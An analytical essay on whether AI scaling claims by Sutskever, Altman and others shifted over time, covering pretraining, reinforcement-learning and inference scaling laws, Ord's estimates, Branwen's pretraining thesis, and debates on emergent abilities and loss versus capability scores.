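Sutskever said that in the age of research, people tinkered and hoped for interesting results. Then GPT-3 and the scaling laws showed everyone that they could get a better model by increasing the size of the neural network, the data and the computing power together. Companies loved this recipe because it was a low-risk way to invest. Money spent on researchers might produce nothing, he said, whereas more data and computing power were sure to produce something. But the supply of data is finite, and the scale is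 already enormous. He said that with a further hundredfold increase "it would be different, for sure," but he didn't think it would transform everything.

The compute formula from 2020 gives a rough idea of what such an increase would do to the loss:

100^(−0.048) ≈ 0.80

The loss would fall by about 20%.

Sutskever thinks the missing thing is generalization, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations. He said that models do this "dramatically worse than people". He described asking a model to fix a bug. It introduces a second bug and, when told about that one, brings back the first. He also imagined two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel agreed that the second would have the better career, and Sutskever said that today's models are like the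 first.

He also suggested that an idea isn't fundamental if it only speeds up what developers could do without it. In reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score, and until then it learns nothing. A value function estimates along the way how well things are going, so the model can learn sooner, just as a chess player who loses a piece can tell that something went wrong before the game ends. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient. But he thinks developers could do the same things without them, "just more slowly", so he considers generalization the more fundamental problem. By this standard, the efficiency gains in Aschenbrenner's forecast wouldn't count as fundamental.

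### The follow-up post

Sutskever told Patel that current methods "will go some distance and then peter out", and that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. Three days after the interview appeared, he posted a clarification on X. As The Decoder (2025) summarized it, scaling would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but "something important" would still be missing.

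Sutskever's post restated something he had already said and dropped the phrase that obscured it, "peter out". Right after using that phrase, he had said that the current approach "will continue to improve" but would still not be "it", the system he has in mind. The post can look like backing down because progress that peters out has more or less stalled, and when Patel asked what stalling would mean, Sutskever described it without objecting to the word. Transformer omitted part of his point about continued improvement when it quoted his division into ages, cutting his remark that a hundredfold increase would certainly make a difference.

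In these statements Sutskever accepts that larger models will keep improving but rejects the idea that this is enough. He is less open about whether he used to think otherwise. Elsewhere in the interview he says plainly that he has changed his mind over the past year about releasing AI gradually, which he now considers more important. But he describes scaling as the history of a whole field, in which "suddenly everyone realized we should scale", and doesn't say what he himself had expected from it. A critic could reasonably ask him, since De Freitas had named him in 2022 as the person who was right about scale.

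In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia invested in SSI, in a deal that will increase the laboratory's computing power about tenfold, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Sutskever told Bloomberg that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". In the Patel interview he had said that SSI already had enough computing power to prove its ideas. He said that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips, but that building the best possible system benefits from far more. Finding an idea first and then scaling it up puts the scale-plus-ideas claim into practice. SSI has published no notable model or paper, so outsiders can't tell whether it has found what he says other laboratories lack.

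### The statements in order

| Date | Speaker and audience | Words | Nearest of the four claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Sutskever, Patel's podcast | "I challenge the claim that next-token prediction cannot surpass human performance" | Leans towards scale-alone without asserting it |
| April 2023 | Altman, event at MIT | "we'll make them better in other ways" | Capability claim, with less weight on size |
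| November 2023 | Altman, Cambridge students | "I think we need another breakthrough" | Scale-plus-ideas claim |
| November 2024 | Altman, Y Combinator interview | "religious level belief" | Capability claim |
| November 2024 | Altman, X | "there is no wall" | Capability claim |
| November 2024 | Sutskever, Reuters | "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever" | Scale-plus-ideas claim |
| January 2025 | Altman, his blog | "we know how to build AGI" | Between scale-plus-ideas and scale-alone |
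| February 2025 | Altman, his blog | "roughly equals the log of the resources" | Capability claim |
| November 2025 | Sutskever, Patel's podcast | "will continue to improve" | Capability claim, with scale-alone rejected |
| November 2025 | Sutskever, X | "something important" | The same |
| February 2026 | Altman, Forbes | "we basically have built AGI" | None, because it gives no method |
| A few days after that remark | Altman, Forbes | "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" | Scale-plus-ideas claim |
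| February 2026 | Altman, Stanford students | "you will graduate into a world with AGI" | None, because it gives only a date |
| July 2026 | Sutskever, Bloomberg | "research that is worthy of scaling up" | Scale-plus-ideas claim |

### Whether either man fits the charge

Altman never states the scale-alone claim in these remarks. A critic can infer it from two of his blog posts, in which he says that he knows how to build AGI and that intelligence grows with resources. Together, these statements seem to imply that AGI is a matter of money, and many readers probably understood him that way. The inference is reasonable, but Altman also said plainly in Cambridge that language models needed something more.

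The Forbes episode fits the pattern much better, though the bold claim is different. Altman said OpenAI had basically built AGI, then defended only the view that it could build AGI after many more breakthroughs. By calling the earlier remark "spiritual", he implied that he had never meant anything stronger, and so presented the two claims as one. That satisfies three of the conditions, if we assume somebody at Forbes pressed him on the remark. To satisfy the last, he would have to claim again that AGI exists, but at Stanford he placed it in the future.

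Altman said in 2023 that a breakthrough was needed, in 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and in 2026 that several breakthroughs were needed. A critic might call this Shackel's vacillation, spread over several years, but someone who kept changing his mind would say the same things. We can tell the two apart only by how the speaker treats his earlier views, and Altman's record on this is poor. He told Y Combinator that OpenAI had started from something like religious faith in scale. At Stanford he described OpenAI's start as an experiment, in which the founders would push scaling as far as they could and "see what happens". He seems to choose freely between these two accounts of the same belief.

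Almost every step of the charge fails against Sutskever. His 2023 remark comes nearest to the bold claim but doesn't make it. When his interview caused confusion, he stated the modest claim together with its limit rather than presenting two claims as one. He has not gone back to suggesting that a bigger predictor might be enough. His silence about his own earlier expectations is at most a lack of candour.

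### Investors, students and researchers

Altman expressed his clearest doubts to students in Cambridge and gave his firmest date for AGI to students at Stanford. This doesn't fit the critics' account of fundraising, which implies that he would promise most to people with money and admit most to people who know the field. At an investor's event, published as Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*, he recalled that after GPT-3 the company "needed a lot more money to keep scaling", because billion-dollar models are hard to run as a pure science experiment. He explained there why OpenAI wanted money but didn't promise what it would create. At Stanford, he defended the company's losses on commercial grounds that depend only on the capability claim, saying that plenty of investors would want to spend a billion dollars this year to make three billion the next.

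Sutskever's doubts about scaling are no more financially disinterested than Altman's confidence in it. His company, SSI, was valued at $32 billion with no product, and investors have little reason to back it unless the large companies are missing something. When he says that they are, he is also making the case for his own company. He may well be right, and he may be sincere.

Public remarks are weak evidence of whether OpenAI tells different audiences different things, because investors and researchers can read the same blog and watch the same interviews. Private remarks would be more telling, but OpenAI is not publicly traded and, as The Stanford Daily notes, doesn't regularly disclose detailed financials. The most useful evidence would be a presentation to investors and an internal research plan, written within a few weeks of each other, that both address whether AGI requires an undiscovered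 idea. If OpenAI told investors that it doesn't but listed the breakthroughs still to be made in its research plan, critics could show that the company made the bold claim to one audience and the modest one to another. A prospectus for a share sale could also serve as a check, since a company must use it to warn buyers about risks that its chief executive may leave out of an interview.

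## Whether the word "scaling" changed its meaning

In 2021, a developer who promised to keep scaling meant more pretraining. By 2025, the same promise could mean more reinforcement learning, or letting the trained model reason for longer before it answers. An advocate who says today that scaling is on track may therefore be defending a different prediction from the one that first drew attention to scaling.

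### What developers scaled at each stage

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, calls 2018 to 2023 the era of pretraining scaling. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, he attributes much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pretraining. He writes that new abilities came from doing "more-or-less the same thing at ever-larger scales".

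The "more or less" covers some real changes. Amodei told Patel that GPT-1 was trained on a narrow range of literary text and generalized poorly to other kinds, and that generalization began only when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a broad collection of web pages. The advice on how to scale also changed. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the 2020 laws favoured larger models trained for fewer steps, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that developers should increase model size and data in proportion. Both sets of laws still described only one process, pretraining, and one result, the loss.

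OpenAI's o1 made reinforcement learning the next thing to scale in late 2024. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics, and earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A common method, GRPO, has the model try each problem several times and compares every attempt with the group's average. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the attempts score

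right: (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ 1.7
wrong: (0 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ −0.6

The algorithm then makes the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these scores. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is one reason developers still need pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that a language model that started from random parameters would hardly ever earn a reward.

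Making this work on a large scale took further inventions, many of them in engineering. Some answers are much longer than others, so a system that waits for a whole batch to finish leaves expensive chips idle. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025) describes the solution, which is to keep feeding in new questions and to update the model while it is still in the middle of an answer. Together these changes make training more than four times as fast as in a standard set-up. Reinforcement learning used little computing power at first. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) on this stage for R1-Zero, or 3.75% of what it had used for pretraining. The computing power OpenAI used for this stage grew more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3.

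Reinforcement learning also made inference scaling worthwhile, because it taught models to reason usefully at length. Ord shows in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that Anthropic's first reasoning model did only a little better than its predecessor when both wrote the same amount. Most of its advantage came from chains of reasoning about 30 times as long. A developer pays for training once, but pays for long reasoning every time someone asks a question.

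Ord thinks companies made this change because pretraining had stalled. *AI in 2025*, a review of the year, argues instead that pretraining hit no wall and that developers changed course when they found "an easier detour". It says the largest models weren't worth offering mainly because they cost too much to run. Later events favour this second explanation, since Amodei said in February 2026 that pretraining was still bringing gains, and OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen unusually fast this year.

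### Nadella's new law and Marcus's reply

On 19 November 2024, at Microsoft's Ignite conference, Satya Nadella said that "we are seeing the emergence of a new scaling law" for test-time or inference-time compute. Two months earlier, OpenAI had published two charts with o1. One showed the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rising steadily with the amount of reinforcement learning, and the other with the time allowed for reasoning. Each chart covered a hundredfold range of computing power.

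In his "shell game" article, Marcus replied that there were now supposed to be three scaling laws, one each for pretraining, post-training and inference, and advised readers to "keep your hands on your wallets". He wrote that the new laws were generalizations from experience, like the first, and would run out in the same way. He called inference scaling expensive and unreliable, because o1 was much better than GPT-4 at some kinds of problem but sometimes no better, whereas GPT-4 had been better than GPT-3 at almost everything. He guessed that the new method suited closed subjects such as mathematics, where developers can generate plenty of reliable practice problems.

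He also complained that the word had lost value. He wrote that it used to mean performance would improve exponentially and could be predicted almost exactly from a model's data and computing power, but now meant only "I think it will get better, not sure how much".

The scaling laws of 2020 predicted loss, not test performance. GPT-3's scores at a single loss ranged from excellent to poor across tests. Researchers later extended the laws to test errors, as Shen and colleagues recount. The gains were not exponential either, since a thousandfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only about 28%. In 2022 Marcus objected that the laws concerned only the prediction of words, but in 2024 he credited them with predicting performance precisely.

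Some of what he said still holds. Many investors and executives probably did believe that the early laws predicted how capable a model would be, and for them the new talk of scaling promised less than they had expected. His guess about closed subjects has also held up fairly well in small experiments. Tan and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems and found that they improved steadily on other mathematics tests and marginally in coding and science, but that the larger models did worse on logic puzzles.

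In one respect, though, the o1 charts implied more than the old laws did, because their vertical axis was a score on a test that people take, which is closer to what Marcus meant by performance than loss is. But the evidence for the trend was much thinner. The charts covered two orders of magnitude on one competition, while some of the 2020 trends held across more than seven. Nadella did call the law "new", but OpenAI had published the curve only two months earlier, and there was too little evidence to call it a law.

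### Patel's complaint about borrowed prestige

Patel made the objection more sharply a year later, in a section of *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* headed "RL scaling is laundering the prestige of pretraining scaling". He grants that pretraining had a clean, general trend across many orders of magnitude, almost as predictable as a physical law, though the trend was a power law, which is "as weak as exponential growth is strong". But he says people were using that record to justify optimism about reinforcement learning, which had "no well fit publicly known trend".

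This is the same complaint about borrowing the precision of scaling laws, applied to a different stage of training. Patel directed it at people who expect AGI soon.

Patel put the point to Amodei in February 2026. As evidence that reinforcement learning scales as pretraining did, Amodei cited other companies' charts, in which scores on contests such as AIME rise with the logarithm of training time. He said Anthropic saw the same thing, but he didn't share its curves, although Patel had asked about public ones.

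### Ord's estimates

Patel's evidence that the trend might be poor came from Ord, who had tried to measure it from the few charts OpenAI had released. On the o1 inference chart, 100 times as much compute raised the AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%. On the reinforcement learning chart, 100 times as much raised it only from about 33% to 66%. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps, so

inference: 60 points / 2 steps = 30 points per tenfold increase
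reinforcement learning: 33 points / 2 steps ≈ 16 points per tenfold increase

Ord treats the second slope as half the first, or 15 points. Going from 20% to 80% by reinforcement learning alone would then take four tenfold steps, which is 10,000 times the compute. In general, multiplying reinforcement learning by some factor achieves as much as multiplying inference by the square root of that factor:

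10 times the reinforcement learning: √10 ≈ 3 times the inference
10,000 times the reinforcement learning: √10,000 = 100 times the inference

Ord checked this in two ways. In a chart from the launch of o3, the score on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as training increased 10,000-fold, or 15.5 points for each tenfold increase. And o3, which had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3 on tests of programming and science. This fits the pattern if OpenAI had again increased the training tenfold, but Ord had no figure for the increase.

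To compare this with pretraining, he counted a hundredfold increase in pretraining as one "GPT level", roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Two earlier studies, one of them about board games, had estimated that it takes about 1,000 times as much inference to match 100 times as much training. By the square-root rule, a GPT level would cost

1,000² = 1,000,000 times the reinforcement learning

Companies had been able to afford such increases because they started with almost no reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning is 1% of the pretraining budget, increasing it tenfold adds about 9% to the cost of training. Once the two budgets are equal, which a chart from xAI suggested was already true of Grok 4, a tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by (1 + 10) / 2 = 5.5. Ord expected perhaps another jump or two in reasoning ability before cheap gains ran out, at 10 or 100 times the amount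 of reinforcement learning used in late 2025.

He gave reinforcement learning and inference separate names, "RL-scaling" and "inference-scaling", because calling both "scaling" obscures a difference he considered important. He argued that inference scaling gives a model more time to solve a problem but does not make it more intelligent. He worried that companies were losing the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, even as they kept "scaling".

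### Objections to extrapolating them

Ord had linked the shallow slope to another of his findings, that reinforcement learning extracts less than a ten-thousandth as much information from each unit of compute as predicting text does. A reader pointed out online that a fixed handicap can't make a line flatter. If a score rises by b points with each tenfold increase in compute C, and reinforcement learning wastes all but a ten-thousandth of that compute, then

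a + b × log₁₀(C / 10,000) = (a − 4b) + b × log₁₀(C)

The line starts lower but climbs as steeply as before. Ord agreed, and worked out a better explanation in the discussion. R1's answers grew steadily from about 500 tokens to 9,000 while DeepSeek was training it. If the compute needed for each step grows in proportion to the number of steps already taken, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. That alone would halve the slope, although he warned that the calculation rested on some large assumptions.

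If he is right, the slope depends partly on how developers train. Some limit the length of answers. Khatri and colleagues cut off overlong reasoning, and Meta penalizes its models for thinking time. But such limits can make the final model worse. When Khatri and colleagues raised the maximum length from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000, the model learned more slowly at first but ended up better.

The same reader also argued that companies had increased compute much faster than they had increased the supply of good practice problems, so the models were overfitting to the problems they had. As compute became expensive, companies would spend more on data and the returns should improve. He guessed that reinforcement learning would need between the 1.5th and the 2nd power of the factor for pretraining, where Ord's estimate implies the 3rd. For one GPT level, that means

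100^1.5 = 1,000 times
100^2 = 10,000 times

instead of a million. Another reader thought the exchange rate mattered less than Ord supposed, because reinforcement learning can teach skills that no amount of ordinary text contains, and a company might pay for those at almost any rate.

Ord's estimate uses results from one company's models, mostly on one mathematics competition, over about a year when methods were changing fast. He also says that his straight lines are presumably the middle of an S-shaped curve. The estimate is good evidence that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning was worth less than a tenfold increase in pretraining in 2025, but weak evidence about what a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning would do.

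### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

When Patel wrote that no well-fitted public trend existed, two groups had in fact just published one. Khatri and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to fit this formula for R, the share of problems that a model solves after an amount of training C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the share at the start, A is a ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B at about 2, as in one set of their tests, a model has made 80% of the gain at twice C_mid, 94% at four times and 99% at ten times. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted the results for the next 50,000.

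The ceiling makes this law very different from the one for pretraining. With a fixed model and fixed training data, more compute cannot lift a run above the ceiling, but other changes can raise it. Doing the arithmetic in the model's last layer more precisely raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison, and a larger model had a much higher ceiling. Sutskever's standard for a fundamental idea excludes only ideas that speed up what developers could do anyway. It would count the more precise arithmetic as fundamental, so it is probably too generous.

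Interconnects judged these curves very far from the "deeply insightful" power law of pretraining and most useful for choosing between training methods. Tan and colleagues, the other group, did fit a power law. They trained models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and predicted the largest model's performance from that of the others. But their "test loss" is the share of mathematics problems a model gets wrong, and it isn't calculated from next-token probabilities. They define the term openly and say they chose it to match the earlier literature. Still, a reader who sees only the graph, with "loss" falling along a straight line, could easily mistake it for the pretraining power law.

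In a 2026 paper, Shen and colleagues pretrained small language models on chess games, then used reinforcement learning to train them on chess puzzles, and found one formula that covers both stages. The lower a model's pretraining loss, the more puzzles it solved after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and the more games it had seen, the faster it improved. The best share of compute to devote to reinforcement learning rose with the total budget. A partial check with a language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern. These results support advocates who regard the two stages as parts of one process, at least for small models and checkable problems.

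*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the sceptics more support. The researchers fitted two curves to the same training runs, one that levels off and one that keeps rising with the logarithm of compute. Over the fitted range, the two were often almost impossible to tell apart. When training continued to nearly twice the compute, a model trained on mathematics followed the logarithmic curve more closely, while a model trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning.

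| Study | What it predicts | How far researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | Loss on text | Some trends across more than seven orders of magnitude; the GPT-3 team followed one for two more |
| Tan and colleagues | Share of mathematics problems wrong | From models of up to 32 billion parameters to one of 72 billion |
| Khatri and colleagues | Share of new problems solved, of the kind used in training | Twice the compute used for fitting, and nearly three times for a larger model |
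| Shen and colleagues | Share of chess puzzles solved | Runs left out of the fit, within the same range |
| Cheng and colleagues | Scores in mathematics, coding and planning | Nearly twice the compute used for fitting |

Patel was therefore slightly out of date in saying there was no public trend, but he was right about the prestige. A formula that has predicted the effect of doubling compute can't support a forecast about a thousandfold increase, especially when an equally good formula implies a plateau.

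Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) is an example of this borrowing. It presents pretraining, reinforcement learning and test-time reasoning as three "scaling axes". For reinforcement learning, it reports that success on the training problems rose with the logarithm of the number of steps, and that accuracy on unseen tasks also rose smoothly. It concludes that Meta is on a "predictable and efficient scaling trajectory" and looks forward to more capable models on the path to "personal superintelligence". The charts support predictable gains on the tasks Meta measured, but they contain no evidence about superintelligence. Meta had also just spent nine months rebuilding its methods, so it was not relying on scale alone.

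### Scaling as any method that turns compute into ability

Advocates can reply that the word's meaning never changed. On their broad definition, scaling always meant finding methods that turn computing power into ability, and pretraining was only the first such method to work so well on language. Alexander's 2026 argument that new paradigms let scaling continue fits this definition.

The reply has some historical support. Sutton wrote in 2019 that both search and learning benefit from more computation, and a chess program that searches more positions before it moves is doing a kind of inference scaling. Amodei's hypothesis, as he recalls it, also covered reinforcement learning from the start. But the reply isn't available to someone who offered the 2020 loss curves as the reason to believe in scaling. That person was relying on the narrow meaning, because those curves are evidence only about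 pretraining.

The broad definition of scaling is informative only if it rules something out. The claims below are all called "scaling", and each is harder to refute than the one above it.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Ten times more pretraining compute will lower the loss by about 10% | A loss well off the curve |
| Practice on a wider range of checkable tasks will improve models at tasks they never practised | Gains that stay within the practised tasks |
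| General methods that exploit compute will beat methods built on human knowledge | A hand-built system that wins and stays ahead |
| Some method will turn more compute into more ability | Almost nothing |

Amodei makes the second claim. He compares today's reinforcement learning to the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and expects models to generalize as developers extend training from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to 48,000 in mathematics, the model got better at coding but not at everything else. This small experiment used a small model and too narrow a mixture of problems to refute him, but a similar result from a large company training on thousands of varied tasks would be serious evidence against his view.

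The last claim is true of nearly any success, because every AI system runs on computing power and companies give more of it to whatever works. If LeCun's world models led to AGI, they would surely use enormous data centres, and someone could credit scaling even though LeCun rejects language models. The same would be true of Marcus's hybrid of neural networks and symbols. Under this claim, a method's failure would show only that it was the wrong method.

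The claim that some way of using compute will always be found is a truism, like Shackel's original motte and unlike the scale-plus-ideas claim. An advocate who predicted AGI from larger language models, and who answers doubts about them with this truism, has retreated to the motte. A fair way to check is to ask what the advocate would have said if o1's curves had been flat. Someone who held the first or second claim would have had to give up a prediction, while someone who held the last could have waited for the next method and called that scaling.

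## Whether falling loss is a reason to expect AGI

An advocate who says that loss keeps falling, and then explains why that should lead to AGI, has not equivocated, because critics can see and dispute the step from the modest claim to the bold one. The argument becomes Shackel's "Motte, therefore Bailey" only if the advocate omits the explanation and presents falling loss as enough. The best-known explanation is in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, where Branwen calls it the pretraining thesis.

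### Branwen's pretraining thesis

Branwen describes an imaginary model learning to predict text one character at a time. He gives rough figures for its loss in bits per character, where one bit is the penalty for giving the correct character a probability of one half.

| Loss in bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing, so it treats every character as equally likely |
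| About 5 | How often letters and spaces occur |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, and how punctuation and plurals work |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to appear near each other |
| About 2 | Enough about word order for sentences to start making sense |
| 1 to 2 | How to sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | As much as a person doing the same task |

The early gains are large and take little that anyone would call intelligence. The later ones are tiny and take much more. Branwen's example is a sentence about Janelle, who ate some ice cream "because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that knows nothing about gendered pronouns, and picks "he" or "she" at random, pays one bit for that choice. The whole sentence has 73 characters, so the mistake costs

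1 bit / 73 characters ≈ 0.014 bits per character

Any reader would notice a wrong pronoun, but it hardly changes a model's average loss. Describing someone as alive and then, ten sentences later, as dead adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. Branwen estimated the remaining gap between a good model and a person at more than 0.4 bits per character, and argued that it must contain everything the model still gets wrong, including errors about cause and effect, common sense and what other people are thinking. "The last bits are deepest," he wrote. A model that closed the gap on every kind of text could do any job that consists of writing text.

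Branwen also explained why a model would learn to reason when it could memorize. Memorizing is easier at first, but a model that stored the sum of every pair of whole numbers below 1,000 would need a million entries. The rule for addition stays the same length however many sums it covers, so once the model has seen enough examples, the rule is the more compact way to predict them. He thought the same pressure toward compact rules would produce more general abilities too.

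Sutskever made a shorter version of the argument in 2023, saying that to predict the next token well, a model must understand the reality that produced it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, who quote him, call the assumption behind this the compression hypothesis. It holds that a model that cannot store all its data must find a shorter summary, and that the shortest summary is something like a simulation of the world. They cite some evidence for it from a language model trained on the board game Othello, in which researchers found an internal representation of the board that influenced its moves. But they point out that hardly anyone has studied whether models with lower loss find simpler summaries.

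Branwen thought the thesis was logically impeccable but had never found it convincing, because it "feels too much like a magic trick". Computer scientists already knew of methods that would produce AI in theory but needed a computer larger than the universe. Pretraining might likewise need more text than exists, or absurdly large models. Or a model might keep learning facts forever, each one lowering its loss slightly, without ever learning to reason. He changed his mind because GPT-3 worked.

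The worry about absorbing facts is still the hardest to answer. The thesis describes what a model could do if it predicted text as well as a person, but not what the next hundredth of a bit will bring. A model can save that much by learning to handle pronouns, or by learning the names of thousands of minor celebrities. Reaching the end of the curve by scale alone would also be extremely expensive. On the 2020 compute formula, halving the loss takes

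2^(1/0.048) ≈ 1.9 million times the compute

For the thesis to matter in practice, the value of each gain has to grow faster than its cost. Branwen's evidence that it might was the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which he thought had roughly halved the loss, from 3.3 to 1.73. However, he seems to have mixed his units. The 3.3 is in bits, and the 1.73 comes from a formula that uses natural logarithms. In the formula's units GPT-2's loss was ln 10, or about 2.30, and the improvement was

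(2.30 − 1.73) / 2.30 ≈ 25%

This correction helps his argument. GPT-3's surprising new abilities came with only half the improvement in loss he supposed, and another thousandfold increase in compute should lower the loss by about as much again. We still can't infer from this what new abilities, if any, that would bring.

### Laws for loss and none for abilities

Narayanan and Kapoor made this their main objection in 2024. They accepted that loss falls predictably, but said that users care about what a model can do rather than how well it predicts text. New abilities had so far arrived with scale, but no law guarantees that they will continue to. Nobody can foresee a halt from the curve itself. Airliners, for example, got faster until the 1970s, when their speeds stopped rising because airlines preferred to save fuel.

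They also suggested why models might stop gaining new abilities while loss kept falling. If language models can do little beyond the tasks represented in their training data, more text will not help once it contains no new tasks. They leaned towards this view, and saw almost no chance that scaling alone would lead to AGI.

Their point about the laws still holds, but the suggestion about training data looks weaker now. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a summary of Pachocki's November 2026 post, reports that OpenAI's models started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. A new result cannot have been in the training data. They might answer that its ingredients were, but most human mathematics is also built from existing ingredients.

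Rushing and Gomez-Lavin object on different grounds. They consider the loss claim easy to test, since it would be false if the curve flattened, but uninteresting, because nobody would care about the curve if it had nothing to do with ability. The version they find interesting is that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls, but it doesn't specify those abilities in advance, so no result can refute it. Supporters of the claim can count any new ability as a success and, if none appears, wait for the next model. Developmental psychologists also talk of emergence, but they try to explain abilities that people are already known to have.

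They add that we may not know how to recognise a new ability. They consider a language model's IQ score meaningless, for example. Psychologists think an IQ test measures something because a person who does well on one reasoning test tends to do well on others, and language models don't show the same pattern.

They object to a badly stated hypothesis, which an advocate could repair by naming an ability and the loss at which it should appear, but hardly anyone has done so. When OpenAI published its models' losses, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would fall where on the graph (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

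OpenAI has now made half of such a prediction. It expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, which specifies the loss but not the capabilities. We may not have to wait long. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November 2026, and since February the company's loss has been falling by about 0.156 a year. If it keeps to that rate,

upper end of the range: (0.732 − 0.70) / 0.156 ≈ 0.2 years
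lower end of the range: (0.732 − 0.68) / 0.156 ≈ 0.3 years

OpenAI would pass through the whole range by about March 2027. People could then argue about whether the results were transformative, but the prediction would have been much easier to check if OpenAI had named a specific result.

### Whether abilities really appear suddenly

The idea that abilities emerge comes largely from a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues, who called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that an emergent ability should also appear sharply and unpredictably, and argued that the sharpness often comes from how researchers score the test.

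If the answer to a sum is ten tokens long and the model independently gets each token right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Probability of each token | Loss per token | Wrong tokens, on average | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
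| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

Whether a model seems to learn addition suddenly can depend on how its answers are scored. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the arithmetic ability of OpenAI's GPT models seemed to jump when only perfect answers counted, but improved gradually when they counted the wrong tokens in each answer. They also made abilities appear to emerge in image models by choosing a stricter scoring method.

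This result helps advocates of scaling in one respect, though critics often use it against them. If an ability grows steadily before anyone notices it, researchers could in principle predict it. In the table's simple case, the last reductions in loss also raise the score most. Going from 0.50 to 0.70 lowers the loss by 0.33 and adds 3 points to the score, whereas going from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers the loss by less than 0.1 and adds 55 points.

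But anyone who needs a correct sum is right to count only perfect answers. To forecast the share of perfect answers, a researcher must know the model's loss on arithmetic, which is a tiny part of its loss on text in general. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that abilities would be predictable if someone found a measure that changes smoothly, but they doubted that finding one would be easy, particularly for tasks that combine several skills.

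### Predicting test scores from loss

Loss can also be used to predict an overall score instead of a single ability. Ivanov did this for 19 reasoning models with published parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A linear formula with two inputs, the loss of the underlying pretrained model and the release date, accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores. So loss is quite informative about ability, at least across a large range of model sizes. However, Ivanov fitted the formula to known scores and has not yet used it to forecast new ones.

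Among models with the same loss, later ones scored higher, by about 6.9 points a year. This is roughly half the rate at which the best open models' scores rose.

The gains that loss doesn't measure are easier to see in the leading companies' own models. In December, Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but stresses that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. The figures below are from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), 机器之心's Chinese report on his post.

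| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are the two models that don't reason at length before answering, and GPT-4.5, the larger one, scored 10 points higher. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss stayed almost the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that rise to reinforcement learning. Scores also rose across three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5, while the loss stayed at 0.279.

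A high loss doesn't prove that a model is weak, either. Ivanov imagines a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, because −ln 0 is infinite. Yet the model could be arbitrarily capable in every other way.

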